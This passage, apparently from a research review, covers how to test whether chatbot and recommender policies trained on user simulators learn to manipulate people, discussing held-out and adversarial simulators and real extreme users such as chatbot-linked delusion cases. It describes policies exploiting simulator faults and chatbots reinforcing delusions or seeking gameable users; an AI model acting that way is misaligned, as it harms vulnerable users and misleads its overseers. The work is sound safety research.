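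In live tests on Taobao, the policy trained with the constraint always sold more goods, by number and by value, than one trained without it. In another comparison, the policy trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator led to a purchase on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two conventional methods that learned directly from the records. It also raised revenue by more than 2%. This second comparison supports the whole approach, including the simulator, but only the first isolates the effect of the constraint.

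On the straight-line viewing model, the same formula with ρ = 1 and μ = 1 gives a reward of 43.3 at the edge of the logged range and 40.1 at the highest intensity, so the policy stays at the edge. With ρ = 0.5, the reward at the highest intensity is 78.2, so the policy chooses that intensity. The guard is as sensitive to its setting as λ is. It also measures only the size of an action, so a small action in an untried direction incurs no penalty, and a chatbot's messages have no obvious norm. A team could instead measure how unlikely a message is under the old policy, but a manipulative message can consist of ordinary words.

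### Testing on a simulator the policy has never met

Shi and colleagues also ran an early version of a held-out test. They trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's records, then tested it in simulators built from records a day, a week and a month later. The policy kept more of its advantage over a random policy when the simulators were built with their method of learning customer behaviour than with a simpler method that copied recorded responses. With the simpler method, the policy did worse than random in the simulator built from records a month later. But each later simulator was built with the same method as the first, so a fault in the method could have carried over to all of them.

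The most informative experiment on held-out simulators checks its results against people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained several copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to be better assistants. They varied only the user simulator, keeping the same learning method, scoring rules and two language models that judged the conversations. All the simulators came from the same larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. They prompted three of them to play the user. One had only a role and a goal, another opened with a real user's first message, and the third had a personality, such as impatience. They fine-tuned the fourth on what real users had typed in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chat assistants.

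Next, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. Each person took at least five turns and chose the better of two answers each time. The assistant trained on the plain role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained on the role-player.

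The researchers also tested each assistant on all the simulators, including one that no assistant had trained with. They fine-tuned this held-out simulator on later WildChat conversations, in which people used different assistants. The judges' scores, out of 100, were as follows.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained on plain role-player | Trained on role-player with personality | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
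|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. On the plain role-player, the assistant trained with it scores as well as the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. On the held-out simulator, it scores almost ten points lower. The human participants put the two assistants in the same order as the held-out simulator did, so testing only on the training simulator would have missed the difference.

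The sizes of the improvements are much less reliable. With the held-out simulator, the role-player's assistant scored 73.0, nearly 12 points more than the untrained assistant, although people did not prefer it. This is possibly because the same kind of judge scored both training and testing, so an assistant that had learned to score well with that kind of judge would keep its advantage with any simulated user. A manipulation study could have the same problem if it changed the simulated user but kept the same language model to decide whether the user's belief had changed, so the team needs to hold out the judge as well.

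The held-out simulator was also built from the same underlying model as the fine-tuned one and trained with the same method on data from the same project. This probably favoured the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator. The human study is the reason to believe the ranking despite this, though it covered only writing tasks in English and did not include the assistants trained on the two more elaborate role-players.

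Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 real conversations. The assistants trained with the three role-players, in order of elaborateness, beat the untrained one 55.4%, 59.9% and 61.3% of the time, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it 68.4% of the time. Using a larger, newer language model as the role-player made no significant difference, but fine-tuning a larger simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. A more capable language model therefore doesn't necessarily make a better test of a policy.

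A fine-tuned simulator still makes extrapolation errors that a policy can exploit. Suh and colleagues suggest limiting these errors by starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but this would also hide any manipulation that takes more turns.

A held-out simulator also has to be kept out of policy selection. If a team tests 50 versions of its policy on the simulator and publishes the one that manipulates most, the team has selected for that simulator's errors too. It is safer to choose the policy first, run the held-out test once, and include an untrained policy for comparison.

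Suppose a chatbot shifts simulated users' beliefs by 14 points in training. It then shifts them by 12 and 11 points in two held-out simulators, both prompted language models from the same family as the training simulator, and by 3 points in a simulator fine-tuned on human conversations. The first three simulators are near copies, so their agreement is closer to one result than three. The fine-tuned simulator might be more realistic, or it might be harder to persuade than people are. A policy can lose most of its effect on a different user model and still work on people, as happened when Dezfouli and colleagues swapped their adversaries. Testing both kinds of simulator on arguments with known human responses would help the team decide which is more realistic.

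## User models trained to be the worst-case opponent of a policy

Testing a policy on a held-out simulator reveals that it relies on a fault in its training simulator only if the held-out simulator does not share that fault. A team can search more directly by training a worst-case user model, which responds in whatever way most lowers the policy's reward, within stated limits. Disagreement penalties and the guard used at Taobao lower the reward for unfamiliar actions, whereas this method changes how the simulated user responds to them.

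A policy trained against such a user model solves a max-min problem:

max over π of [ min over *u* in *U* of *V*(π, *u*) ]

Here *V*(π, *u*) is the return of policy π with user model *u*, and *U* is the set of user models the team allows. The inner step finds the user model in *U* that gives a policy its lowest return, and the outer step chooses the policy whose lowest return is highest. If *U* contains an accurate model of real people, the chosen policy's return with them will be at least that minimum.

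### Four users

Suppose three users give two policies these rewards.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

A has the higher average reward, but B does better in the worst case. The better choice depends partly on how common User 3 is. If one person in a hundred responds like User 3 and the rest respond like the other two, A averages 8.92 and B averages 5.99, so choosing B gives up about a third of A's average reward.

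If we add a fourth user who gives 0 to everything, both worst cases drop to 0. The worst case then no longer distinguishes A from B, or from any other policy, although the averages of A and B still differ, at 4.75 and 4.25.

The team could neutralise the user who gives 0 to everything by measuring how far each policy falls short of the better one for each user. Neither policy falls short with that user. A's largest shortfall is 4, with User 3, and B's is 3, with Users 1 and 2, so B wins again. But this doesn't help if a fault in the user model makes the fourth user give 9 to A and 0 to B. A then wins on the average, the worst case and the shortfall, so the adversary needs plausibility limits of its own.

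### The training loop

Engineers first posed this problem with an opponent that did not learn. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible environments in advance and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, note that this is computationally practical for small problems whose states fit in a table, but larger problems need approximations.

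Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained the opponent too. Their simulated robots learned to run, hop and swim while a second policy, the adversary, pushed them at chosen points such as the feet. At each step, the adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's. With a simulated user as the adversary, the same loop has four steps:

1. Fit a user model to human data.
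2. Hold the user model fixed and train the policy to raise its return.
3. Hold the policy fixed and train the user model to lower that return, penalising any change that breaks the limits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither side improves much.

The repetition matters because a policy trained against a fixed opponent can simply learn that opponent's habits.

When nothing pushed the robots, the best policy trained with the adversary scored 5,444 on a two-legged running robot, compared with 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 on a walking robot, compared with 5,418. It scored slightly lower than ordinary training on hopping and swimming. Policies trained with the adversary also performed better when the robots' mass or the ground's friction changed.

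Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task. A simulated user who gives 0 to everything poses the same problem. They limit the adversary by capping its force, but a simulated user is harder to limit because it has no single quantity like force to cap.

### Why one opponent may not be enough

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the adversary's choice is predictable, the robot learns to lean against that wind and may topple when it stops. Similarly, a sales chatbot whose only simulated opponent leaves at the third message may learn to fit its whole pitch into two messages, which would do badly with a customer who distrusts a rushed pitch.

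They tested this by repeating the training with different random starting points and then swapping the adversaries between runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained against three, with one drawn at random for each session, remained robust against all of them.

The researchers also tested a hopping robot under changed mass and friction.

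| Training | Reward over a range of mass and friction | Reward on harder combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 472 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 1,565 |
| Random mass and friction | 2,662 | 1,636 |

The last method had the advantage of training on the same range used in the first test. It did worse than ordinary training on a running robot, scoring 3,864 compared with 5,659. Using more than three adversaries did not help the hopping robot, perhaps because each got less training. On a four-legged robot, one adversary did about as well as several. A team using this method on simulated users should therefore try a few opponents and swap them between runs, but three may not be the right number for people.

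### RAMBO

Robots in simulation can practise against an adversary in the same physics engine that tests them. Recommender teams usually have only logs. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, adapted the method to this situation by turning the learned model of the environment into the adversary. In terms of users, the allowed set is

*U* = { *u* : average over logged situations of TV(*u*, *û*)² ≤ ξ },

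where *û* is the user model fitted to the logs, TV is total variation distance and ξ is the tolerance. If the real users fall within this set, the policy's worst-case return in the set is a lower bound on its real return.

The limit applies to an average over the logged situations. With ξ = 0.0001, a user model can differ from the fitted one by one percentage point in every logged situation, or match it in almost all of them and be completely different in one out of 10,000. The limit does not apply outside the logged situations.

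Finding the worst model in this set is hard, so RAMBO approximates it. It trains the model to minimise

λ*V*(π, *u*) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes).

The likelihood term keeps the model accurate on the records, while the other term lowers the policy's return. Because λ is small (0.0003 in the experiments), the likelihood term dominates where there are data. Elsewhere, only the term that lowers the return affects the model. The algorithm first fits the model to the records. It then generates simulated sequences of two or five steps from recorded states, trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps, updates the model with the formula above, and repeats.

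On 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 694 for the same method without the adversarial updates and 413 for the disagreement penalty, MOPO. However, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset and reported the best, which on some datasets was the one that turned off the adversarial updates. When they chose the setting without testing it in the real environment, the total was 786. On maze tasks, RAMBO scored only 67 in total, compared with 378 for the best method that used no model.

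In the straight-line example, an adversarial user model would match the logs and predict zero viewing beyond the logged range. The policy would therefore stay at the edge of that range, which avoids the absurd predictions but misses the real peak.

For a team studying manipulation, the larger drawback is that its policy would never try a tactic missing from the logs, because the adversarial user model gives 0 to everything outside the data.

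### Imitating people or opposing the policy

Papers on user simulators also use "adversarial" to describe adversarial imitation, which has a different aim. This method trains the user model against a discriminator, a program trained to tell real users from simulated ones. The user model is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes it for a real user, whether this helps or hurts the policy. This can make the user model more realistic on average, but it does not search for the responses that would expose a particular policy's weaknesses.

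Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, trained simulated callers to imitate those in recorded restaurant searches, some by ordinary fitting and some against a discriminator. Policies trained on the best discriminator-trained callers succeeded 82.9% of the time across a set of test simulators, compared with 74.6% for policies trained on the best ordinarily fitted callers. Almost all of this advantage came from one rule-based test simulator. On the learned simulators, the rates were 77.2% and 76.4%.

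When people used the systems, 88.2% and 86.6% of conversations succeeded. With about 200 conversations per system, that difference is well within the margin of error. The simulated callers trained with a discriminator were more varied but worse at predicting what the recorded callers did next, so the simulator with the higher predictive accuracy was again not the more useful one.

*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) trains a model of users' clicks against a reward function trained to tell real clicks from simulated ones. This min-max training makes the user model look more like a worst-case opponent, but the recommender's policy is not involved in it and trains on the user model afterwards. Chen and colleagues prove that, with one standard choice of settings, the min-max problem is equivalent to fitting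 the clicks by maximum likelihood. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) also combines a user model fitted to clicks with a discriminator.

In a recent version, *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) simulated users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. They trained a language model on real users' messages, then a discriminator to judge after each message whether the user was real. For the two simulated messages in each conversation that looked least human, they generated eight alternatives and trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing one. They repeated the process three times, with a new discriminator each time.

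Before this process, human judges picked the real conversation out of a pair 67% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges were team members who knew how the simulators tended to behave, so this was a fairly demanding test.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes, such as mishandling a user's distress, with real users and with simulated ones. The correlation between the two sets of rates rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds and was 0.78 after three. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 14 chatbots, and a language model with no special training reached 0.63. Still, the result suggests that imitation can help a simulator expose a chatbot's ordinary failures.

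### Limits for the opponent

A team can train a user model to defeat the policy and, to keep it realistic, penalise it whenever a discriminator recognises it as simulated. But the discriminator has learned from ordinary conversations, so it may reject an unusual but real person, or accept an inhuman response of a kind it has never seen.

Another limit keeps the adversary close to a fitted user model, as in RAMBO. This works well where there is plenty of data. Extending the limit outside the data would stop the adversary from predicting zero everywhere, but would also keep it close to the fitted model's errors. Outside the data, the team needs the hard, statistical and dynamic limits described earlier, or new human responses.

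A team can also require the adversary to fit human data nearly as well as the fitted model does. Suppose viewers left after 50 of 1,000 recorded videos, so the best-fitting leaving rate is 5%. If the team allows the log-likelihood to fall by up to 1.92, the usual cut-off for a 95% confidence interval, the adversary can use any rate from about 3.8% to 6.5%. If the rate is the same after every video, the simulated viewer would watch between 15 and 26 videos on average, compared with 20 for the fitted model.

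That range reflects uncertainty about the average viewer. Individuals vary much more, and a real person who leaves after 1% of videos would fall outside the range. To include such people, the team has to estimate the spread of leaving rates across individuals, using several sessions from each, and limit the adversary to rates within that spread.

If the limits on an adversary are too loose, the policy trained against it becomes too cautious. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) measured how much ordinary reward is lost to robustness, using simulated robots whose observations an adversary could distort. On a hopping robot, their method earned a reward of 1,569 under the strongest attack, 39% more than the next best method's 1,129. With no attack, it earned 2,600, 27% less than the other method's 3,555. This trade-off may be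 worthwhile for a robot near people, but it would be a poor one if the attack could never happen.

### Resistant users and susceptible users

In a study of manipulation, the policy's reward and the harm it does are different quantities, and they often rise together. A user who lowers the policy's reward by leaving at once also escapes harm. An adversary that minimises reward will therefore miss the people a policy can hurt most. The team needs a separate measure of harm, *H*(π, *u*), such as how far the policy moves people towards a false belief compared with a neutral policy. It can then ask two questions about a finished policy:

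- Does the finding survive? Find the allowed user model with the smallest *H*.
- Is the policy safe? Find the allowed user model with the largest *H*.

The set *U* should differ between testing a finding and testing safety. To test a finding, each user model in *U* should represent a whole population that fits the human data, and the adversary should look for the least susceptible population. If *U* contained individuals instead, the smallest harm would nearly always be zero, because many real people will not change their minds whatever a chatbot tells them, and the test would reject nearly every finding. To test safety, the adversary should look for the most susceptible individual the limits allow, because a policy can be unacceptable even if it harms only a few people.

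Suppose a chatbot moves 7% of simulated users at least 40 points towards a false claim. Researchers then freeze the chatbot and train a population of simulated users to resist it, while requiring them to respond as people did in earlier experiments. The chatbot still moves 4% of this population that far, and a neutral chatbot moves nobody, so the finding survives. If the figure had dropped to zero, the human data would have been compatible with no effect but would not have ruled out an effect.

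The simulated users in the resistant population can unrealistically ignore any tactic that was not in the earlier experiments. To prevent this, the team can require that messages with nearly the same content have nearly the same effect, or test the new tactic on a few volunteers where this is ethical. The team should also make simulated users leave conversations at the same rate as humans, so that the adversary can't remove the effect by ending every conversation.

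The team can also retrain the chatbot against the resistant population. If it still learns to manipulate, the incentive to do so doesn't depend on unusually gullible users. If it stops, this may be because manipulation is no longer rewarded when users are more stubborn than real people.

### Difficult customers for language-model agents

So far, researchers have mostly used opposing user simulators to test whether agents can complete tasks. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) designed by hand four kinds of difficult customer, who ask for services that don't exist, go off topic, lose their temper, or send incomplete messages. Extra checks ensure that each customer still gives the agent all the information it needs.

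Simulated customers who wandered off the subject lowered success rates the most, by 29.1% on average relative to cooperative customers. A small language model trained only on cooperative customers averaged 78.8% success across all five types, while one trained on a mixture that included difficult ones averaged 86.9%. Nine human evaluators preferred these simulated customers to simpler prompted ones about 70% of the time, but they did not compare the simulated customers with real ones. Nobody measured how common each type is.

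*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) replaced the hand-written types with a search. Its simulator, StressSim, tracks the customer's goals, plans the next turn and then writes the message. For each task, a language model repeatedly rewrites the planning instructions to try to make the agent fail, using records of earlier conversations. The search uses 20 conversations per task.

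StressSim has explicit plausibility limits. The customer must supply all the necessary information, sound natural, be consistent, avoid obstruction and excessive repetition, and genuinely pursue the goal. A language model judges whether each conversation meets these conditions. The adversary's score is

−(share of subtasks the agent completes) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 otherwise).

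A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one scores −5 or less, so the search gains nothing from an invalid conversation by itself. But because the search compares average scores, instructions that make the agent fail completely and produce fewer than 20% invalid conversations could still score higher than instructions under which the agent always succeeds. The researchers discard invalid conversations from the final results, so these can inflate the reported failures only if the judge misses them.

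The experiment tested agents on 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, using five valid conversations per task to estimate how often an agent would succeed in all four of four attempts.

| Agent | Standard customer | Instructions tuned on GPT-5.4-nano | Instructions tuned on Gemini 3.8 Flash | Instructions tuned on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.0% | 18.4% | 10.0% | Not tested |
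| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% | 26.4% | 30.4% | 11.2% |

The drop is smaller for single attempts. When the instructions were tuned on the agent itself, success fell from 58.8% to 38.4% for Gemini and from 48.0% to 33.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions tuned on the other two models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a team that had used only those would have thought the agent could cope with difficult customers.

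The search also missed some effective opponents. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of travel and restaurant bookings, all three agents did worse with a customer that Shim and colleagues designed by hand to ask for unavailable services than with StressSim's customer. Gemini succeeded four times out of four on 16.0% of tasks with the hand-designed customer and on 62.0% with StressSim's. Even so, 98% of the hand-designed customer's conversations were valid at the first attempt. A search may therefore miss users who are much harder for an agent than the worst it finds.

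Two people checked the validity judge on 100 conversations and mostly agreed with its overall verdicts, scoring 0.68 and 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge tended to be too strict about whether the customer had supplied all the information. Both people applied the same written rules as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that real customers behave like StressSim's.

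### Retuning the adversary for each policy

Learned adversaries have settings, such as how fast they learn and how long they train. Andam and colleagues tried 432 combinations of settings for one type of adversary against robots trained with six different defences. For each defence, they listed the 5% of combinations that did the most damage, and the lists had little in common. An adversary tuned against one robot could therefore be weak against another and make it look more robust than it was.

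They responded by testing each robot against 2,328 adversaries, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. One running robot scored 5,666 with no attack and −89 under the worst one. In a smaller comparison, random samples of 7 to 56 combinations never found a stronger attack than the full search, though larger samples came closer.

Averages over many adversaries can also mislead. The robot with the best average and median had some catastrophic failures, while another had none. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum and the average over the worst few per cent of adversaries. For a walking robot, which of two defences ranked higher depended on whether that second average covered less or more than about the worst 2% of adversaries.

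These results come from robots with distorted observations, but the StressSim results show the same dependence on the agent in conversations. In a manipulation study, badly tuned resistant users may let a simulator exploit survive and look like real manipulation, while badly tuned susceptible users may make a harmful policy look safe. The team should retune both types of user for every policy it compares, with the same search budget each time, and report how many adversaries it tried.

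## Real people whose behaviour looks implausible

A team that searches for the most susceptible simulated user within set limits doesn't test its policy on anyone outside them. Some real people fall outside limits that most teams would think generous. Court reports and medical papers describe a young woman who once spent more than 16 hours in a day on Instagram, a man who played a computer game for 50 hours with only brief naps, and a girl of 13 who developed delusions of grandeur after three months of messages with a chatbot. If simulated users did these things, many teams would attribute the behaviour to faults in the simulator.

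### Sixteen hours in one day

The 16-hour figure comes from a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman, whom court documents identify as K.G.M., had sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube, saying that their products had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, if he knew that she had once spent over 16 hours on the app in a single day. "That sounds like problematic use," he replied, according to the broadcaster KRDO. The newspaper The Republic also reports that her use peaked at more than 16 hours, and that she testified to feeling she would miss something whenever she was not on Instagram.

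Average Instagram use was 40 minutes a day in 2023 and 46 in 2026, according to internal documents described in Roya News' *Documents Reveal Instagram Monitored Minors’ Activity*, though the 2026 figure may have been a target. Using Instagram for 16 hours a day is physically possible, but it is more than 20 times either figure, and almost any statistical limit based on ordinary users would flag it.

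A check on average use could miss such a day. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Google lawyer on YouTube* that YouTube's lawyer told the jury K.G.M. had watched YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years. The Instagram figure is for a different service, but the two figures could both be true even of the same service, since one 16-hour day adds only about half a minute to a five-year daily average.

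The hours came up in lawyers' questions and statements, and the jury did not have to rule on them. It found that YouTube was negligent in the design or operation of its service and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported that the jurors found Meta negligent too. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

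The trial is better evidence that a person can use Instagram for 16 hours than of why K.G.M. did so. Under cross-examination, she confirmed that no doctor had ever diagnosed her with a social media addiction, and some of her testimony about what had affected her mental health contradicted her earlier deposition (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*). Long hours also do not establish harm by themselves. A YouTube vice president testified that his children watched for five to six hours a day and that this was very good for them (ABA Journal, *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*).

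### Gaming marathons and heavy play

*Sudden gamer death* (Kuperczko, Kenyeres and colleagues, 2022) lists 24 deaths linked to playing video games, nearly all of them between 2002 and 2021. In 18 cases, the person had played for about a day to several days with minimal rest. One South Korean man played for 86 hours in 2002, pausing only to buy cigarettes and use the toilet. Another played StarCraft for 50 hours in 2005, with brief naps. A rule that every simulated user must take a six-hour break each day would reject both men's behaviour as implausible.

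The cases come mostly from online newspapers because a search of the medical literature found nothing relevant. Autopsy results were available for only a few, and some of the deaths may have had little to do with gaming. One man who died after 22 hours of streaming had overdosed on fentanyl. The researchers very roughly estimate one death a year for every 30 million young male players with a gaming disorder. This estimate is little help in judging how often people play for 50 hours, since those who survive rarely make the news.

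Game logs are more useful for estimating the rate of heavy play. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed logs from China for the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the government restricted children's playing time in November 2019. It counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week. An average of 0.77% of gamer profiles met that definition before the restriction and 0.88% after it. About 188 million profiles were active each week, so roughly 1.5 million were heavy before the restriction. Average playtime in that period was 1.64 hours a week per profile, compared with more than 24 hours for a heavy one.

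Someone who splits their play across three profiles may play heavily without any one profile showing it, and some heavy profiles may be shared by whole families. Researchers also disagree about whether heavy gaming is a disorder or a way of coping with other problems.

### Delusions that grow over months

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained chat logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per person. A language model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. Its labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time on a test sample.

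All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or romantic interest towards it. When a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who are already deeply attached may both express romantic interest and talk for longer.

Some users continued their relationship with the chatbot across conversations. One asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept refining it. A simulated user that starts afresh in every session could not do this.

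Moore and colleagues recruited partly through a support group and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Their study can therefore describe how such cases develop but not how common they are.

Doctors have also published individual cases that make it harder to blame the chatbot alone. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping when she reached hospital, so doctors investigated physical causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice during a drug-induced manic episode. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old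 man who already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

A chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't cause, so a team studying manipulation needs to know how people who are already ill respond. These users are also the least likely to resemble the team's human baseline.

### How common the extremes are

The most widely cited rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding the rates would count some people twice. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

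OpenAI worked with clinicians on written definitions of these signs and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched them. The figures are not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anything. OpenAI warned that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. If the true rate were 0.05%, and the system caught 80% of real cases but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would report a rate of 0.07%. Three in seven of the people it flagged would then be false positives.

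A weekly rate also doesn't determine the yearly rate, which could be anywhere from 0.07% of users, if the same people show signs every week, to 3.6%, if different people do each week.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The study found severe "reality distortion potential", for example where Claude confirmed a delusional belief, in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, it found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as stating it with conviction or acting on it.

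The second figure is probably too low, since people don't always tell a chatbot what they went on to believe or do. The ratings are also less exact than they look. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one.

These rates are per conversation, and converting them to rates per user requires knowing how the conversations were distributed among users. Suppose 100,000 people have a million conversations in a week, and 760 of those are severe. The severe conversations affect 0.76% of users if each involves a different person, but only 0.076% if 76 people have ten each.

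Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some of the people who gave these a thumbs-up may therefore be gameable users, and training a policy on ratings would give it an incentive to seek them out.

### What a study with no cases can rule out

Suppose a team watches *n* people and none of them shows a certain behaviour. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the study leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

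(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of *p*, a team therefore needs to observe about 3/*p* people and find no cases.

| Behaviour | Rate | Sample needed to exclude that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour shown by one user in 50 | 2% | 150 people |
| Gaming over four hours a day, six days a week | 0.77% | 390 profiles |
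| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 2,000 weekly users |
| Signs of psychosis or mania on ChatGPT | 0.07% | 4,300 weekly users |
| Severe reality distortion potential with Claude | 0.076% | 3,900 conversations |
| Signs of an adopted distorted belief with Claude | 0.048% | 6,200 conversations |

A study of 150 people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone with a trait that affects 0.07% of users. The researchers should therefore expect to report that nobody in their sample showed the behaviour, whether or not such people exist. If one person in a sample of *n* does show it, the upper bound on its frequency rises to about 4.7/*n*.

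The rule assumes that the people are a random sample of the users in question, that the researchers would notice the behaviour, and that they watch for long enough for it to occur. The sample size is also the number of people, not the number of sessions. In the earlier example of 999 viewing sessions from 37 people, if no session were extreme, the upper bound on the share of people who have extreme sessions would be about 8%, not 0.3%.

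### Who is missing from the data

Paid studies rarely meet these conditions. Researchers have good ethical reasons to exclude people with a history of psychosis from an experiment on persuasion, and someone who hasn't slept for a week is unlikely to sign up for one. Even if such people took part, most persuasion experiments are too short to show a change that takes three months.

If people who show signs of psychosis or mania are a fifth as likely as others to join a study, their share of the sample falls from 0.07% to about 0.014%. The number of participants needed to rule out the original rate then rises from 4,300 to about 21,400. If the study screens out all such people, no sample size can rule out that rate.

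Logs include people who would never join a study, but the extremes often disappear when researchers prepare the data. An account that is active for 16 hours looks like a bot or a shared login, so researchers may reasonably delete it. If the heavy players that Zendle and colleagues counted are the ones with the most hours, trimming the top 1% of values removes all of them. People also split their use between accounts. K.G.M. testified that as a child she had set up several accounts on both Instagram and YouTube so that she could like and comment on her own posts.

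Most research datasets cover only part of a person's activity. *Cross-cultural patterns in mobile playtime* reports that earlier studies of playing time mostly used logs from one or a few games and restricted samples of players. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues that general collections of chat logs lack the long histories and the topics found in vulnerable people's conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not follow a person across conversations.

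Sampling sessions at random over-represents heavy users, since a person with 50 sessions is 50 times as likely to appear as a person with one. A team should therefore decide before sampling whether its limit applies to people or to sessions. It should also keep a copy of the uncleaned log and check a sample of the removed accounts by hand.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A plausibility limit set at the 99th percentile of real users' behaviour will, by design, wrongly flag one real user in 100. For a service with 800 million weekly users, that is 8 million people, perhaps including everyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania. A looser limit would flag fewer real people but miss more of the implausible simulator responses that a policy could exploit.

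Suppose a team has 100 apparent manipulation findings, of which 40 are real and 60 are simulator exploits. A strict limit rejects 57 exploits and 16 real findings, while a lenient one rejects 42 exploits and 2 real findings. Moving from the strict limit to the lenient one therefore adds 15 false acceptances and avoids 14 false rejections. The lenient limit is better if a false rejection is more than about 7% worse than a false acceptance.

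In practice, false rejections will often do more harm than false alarms. A false alarm may delay a useful product, and repeated ones would give people good reason to ignore this kind of research, but anyone who doubts a published finding can test it. People have little reason to revisit a finding that a team has dismissed as a simulator fault. If the policy then goes into use, it may harm too few people for the harm to show up in any average.

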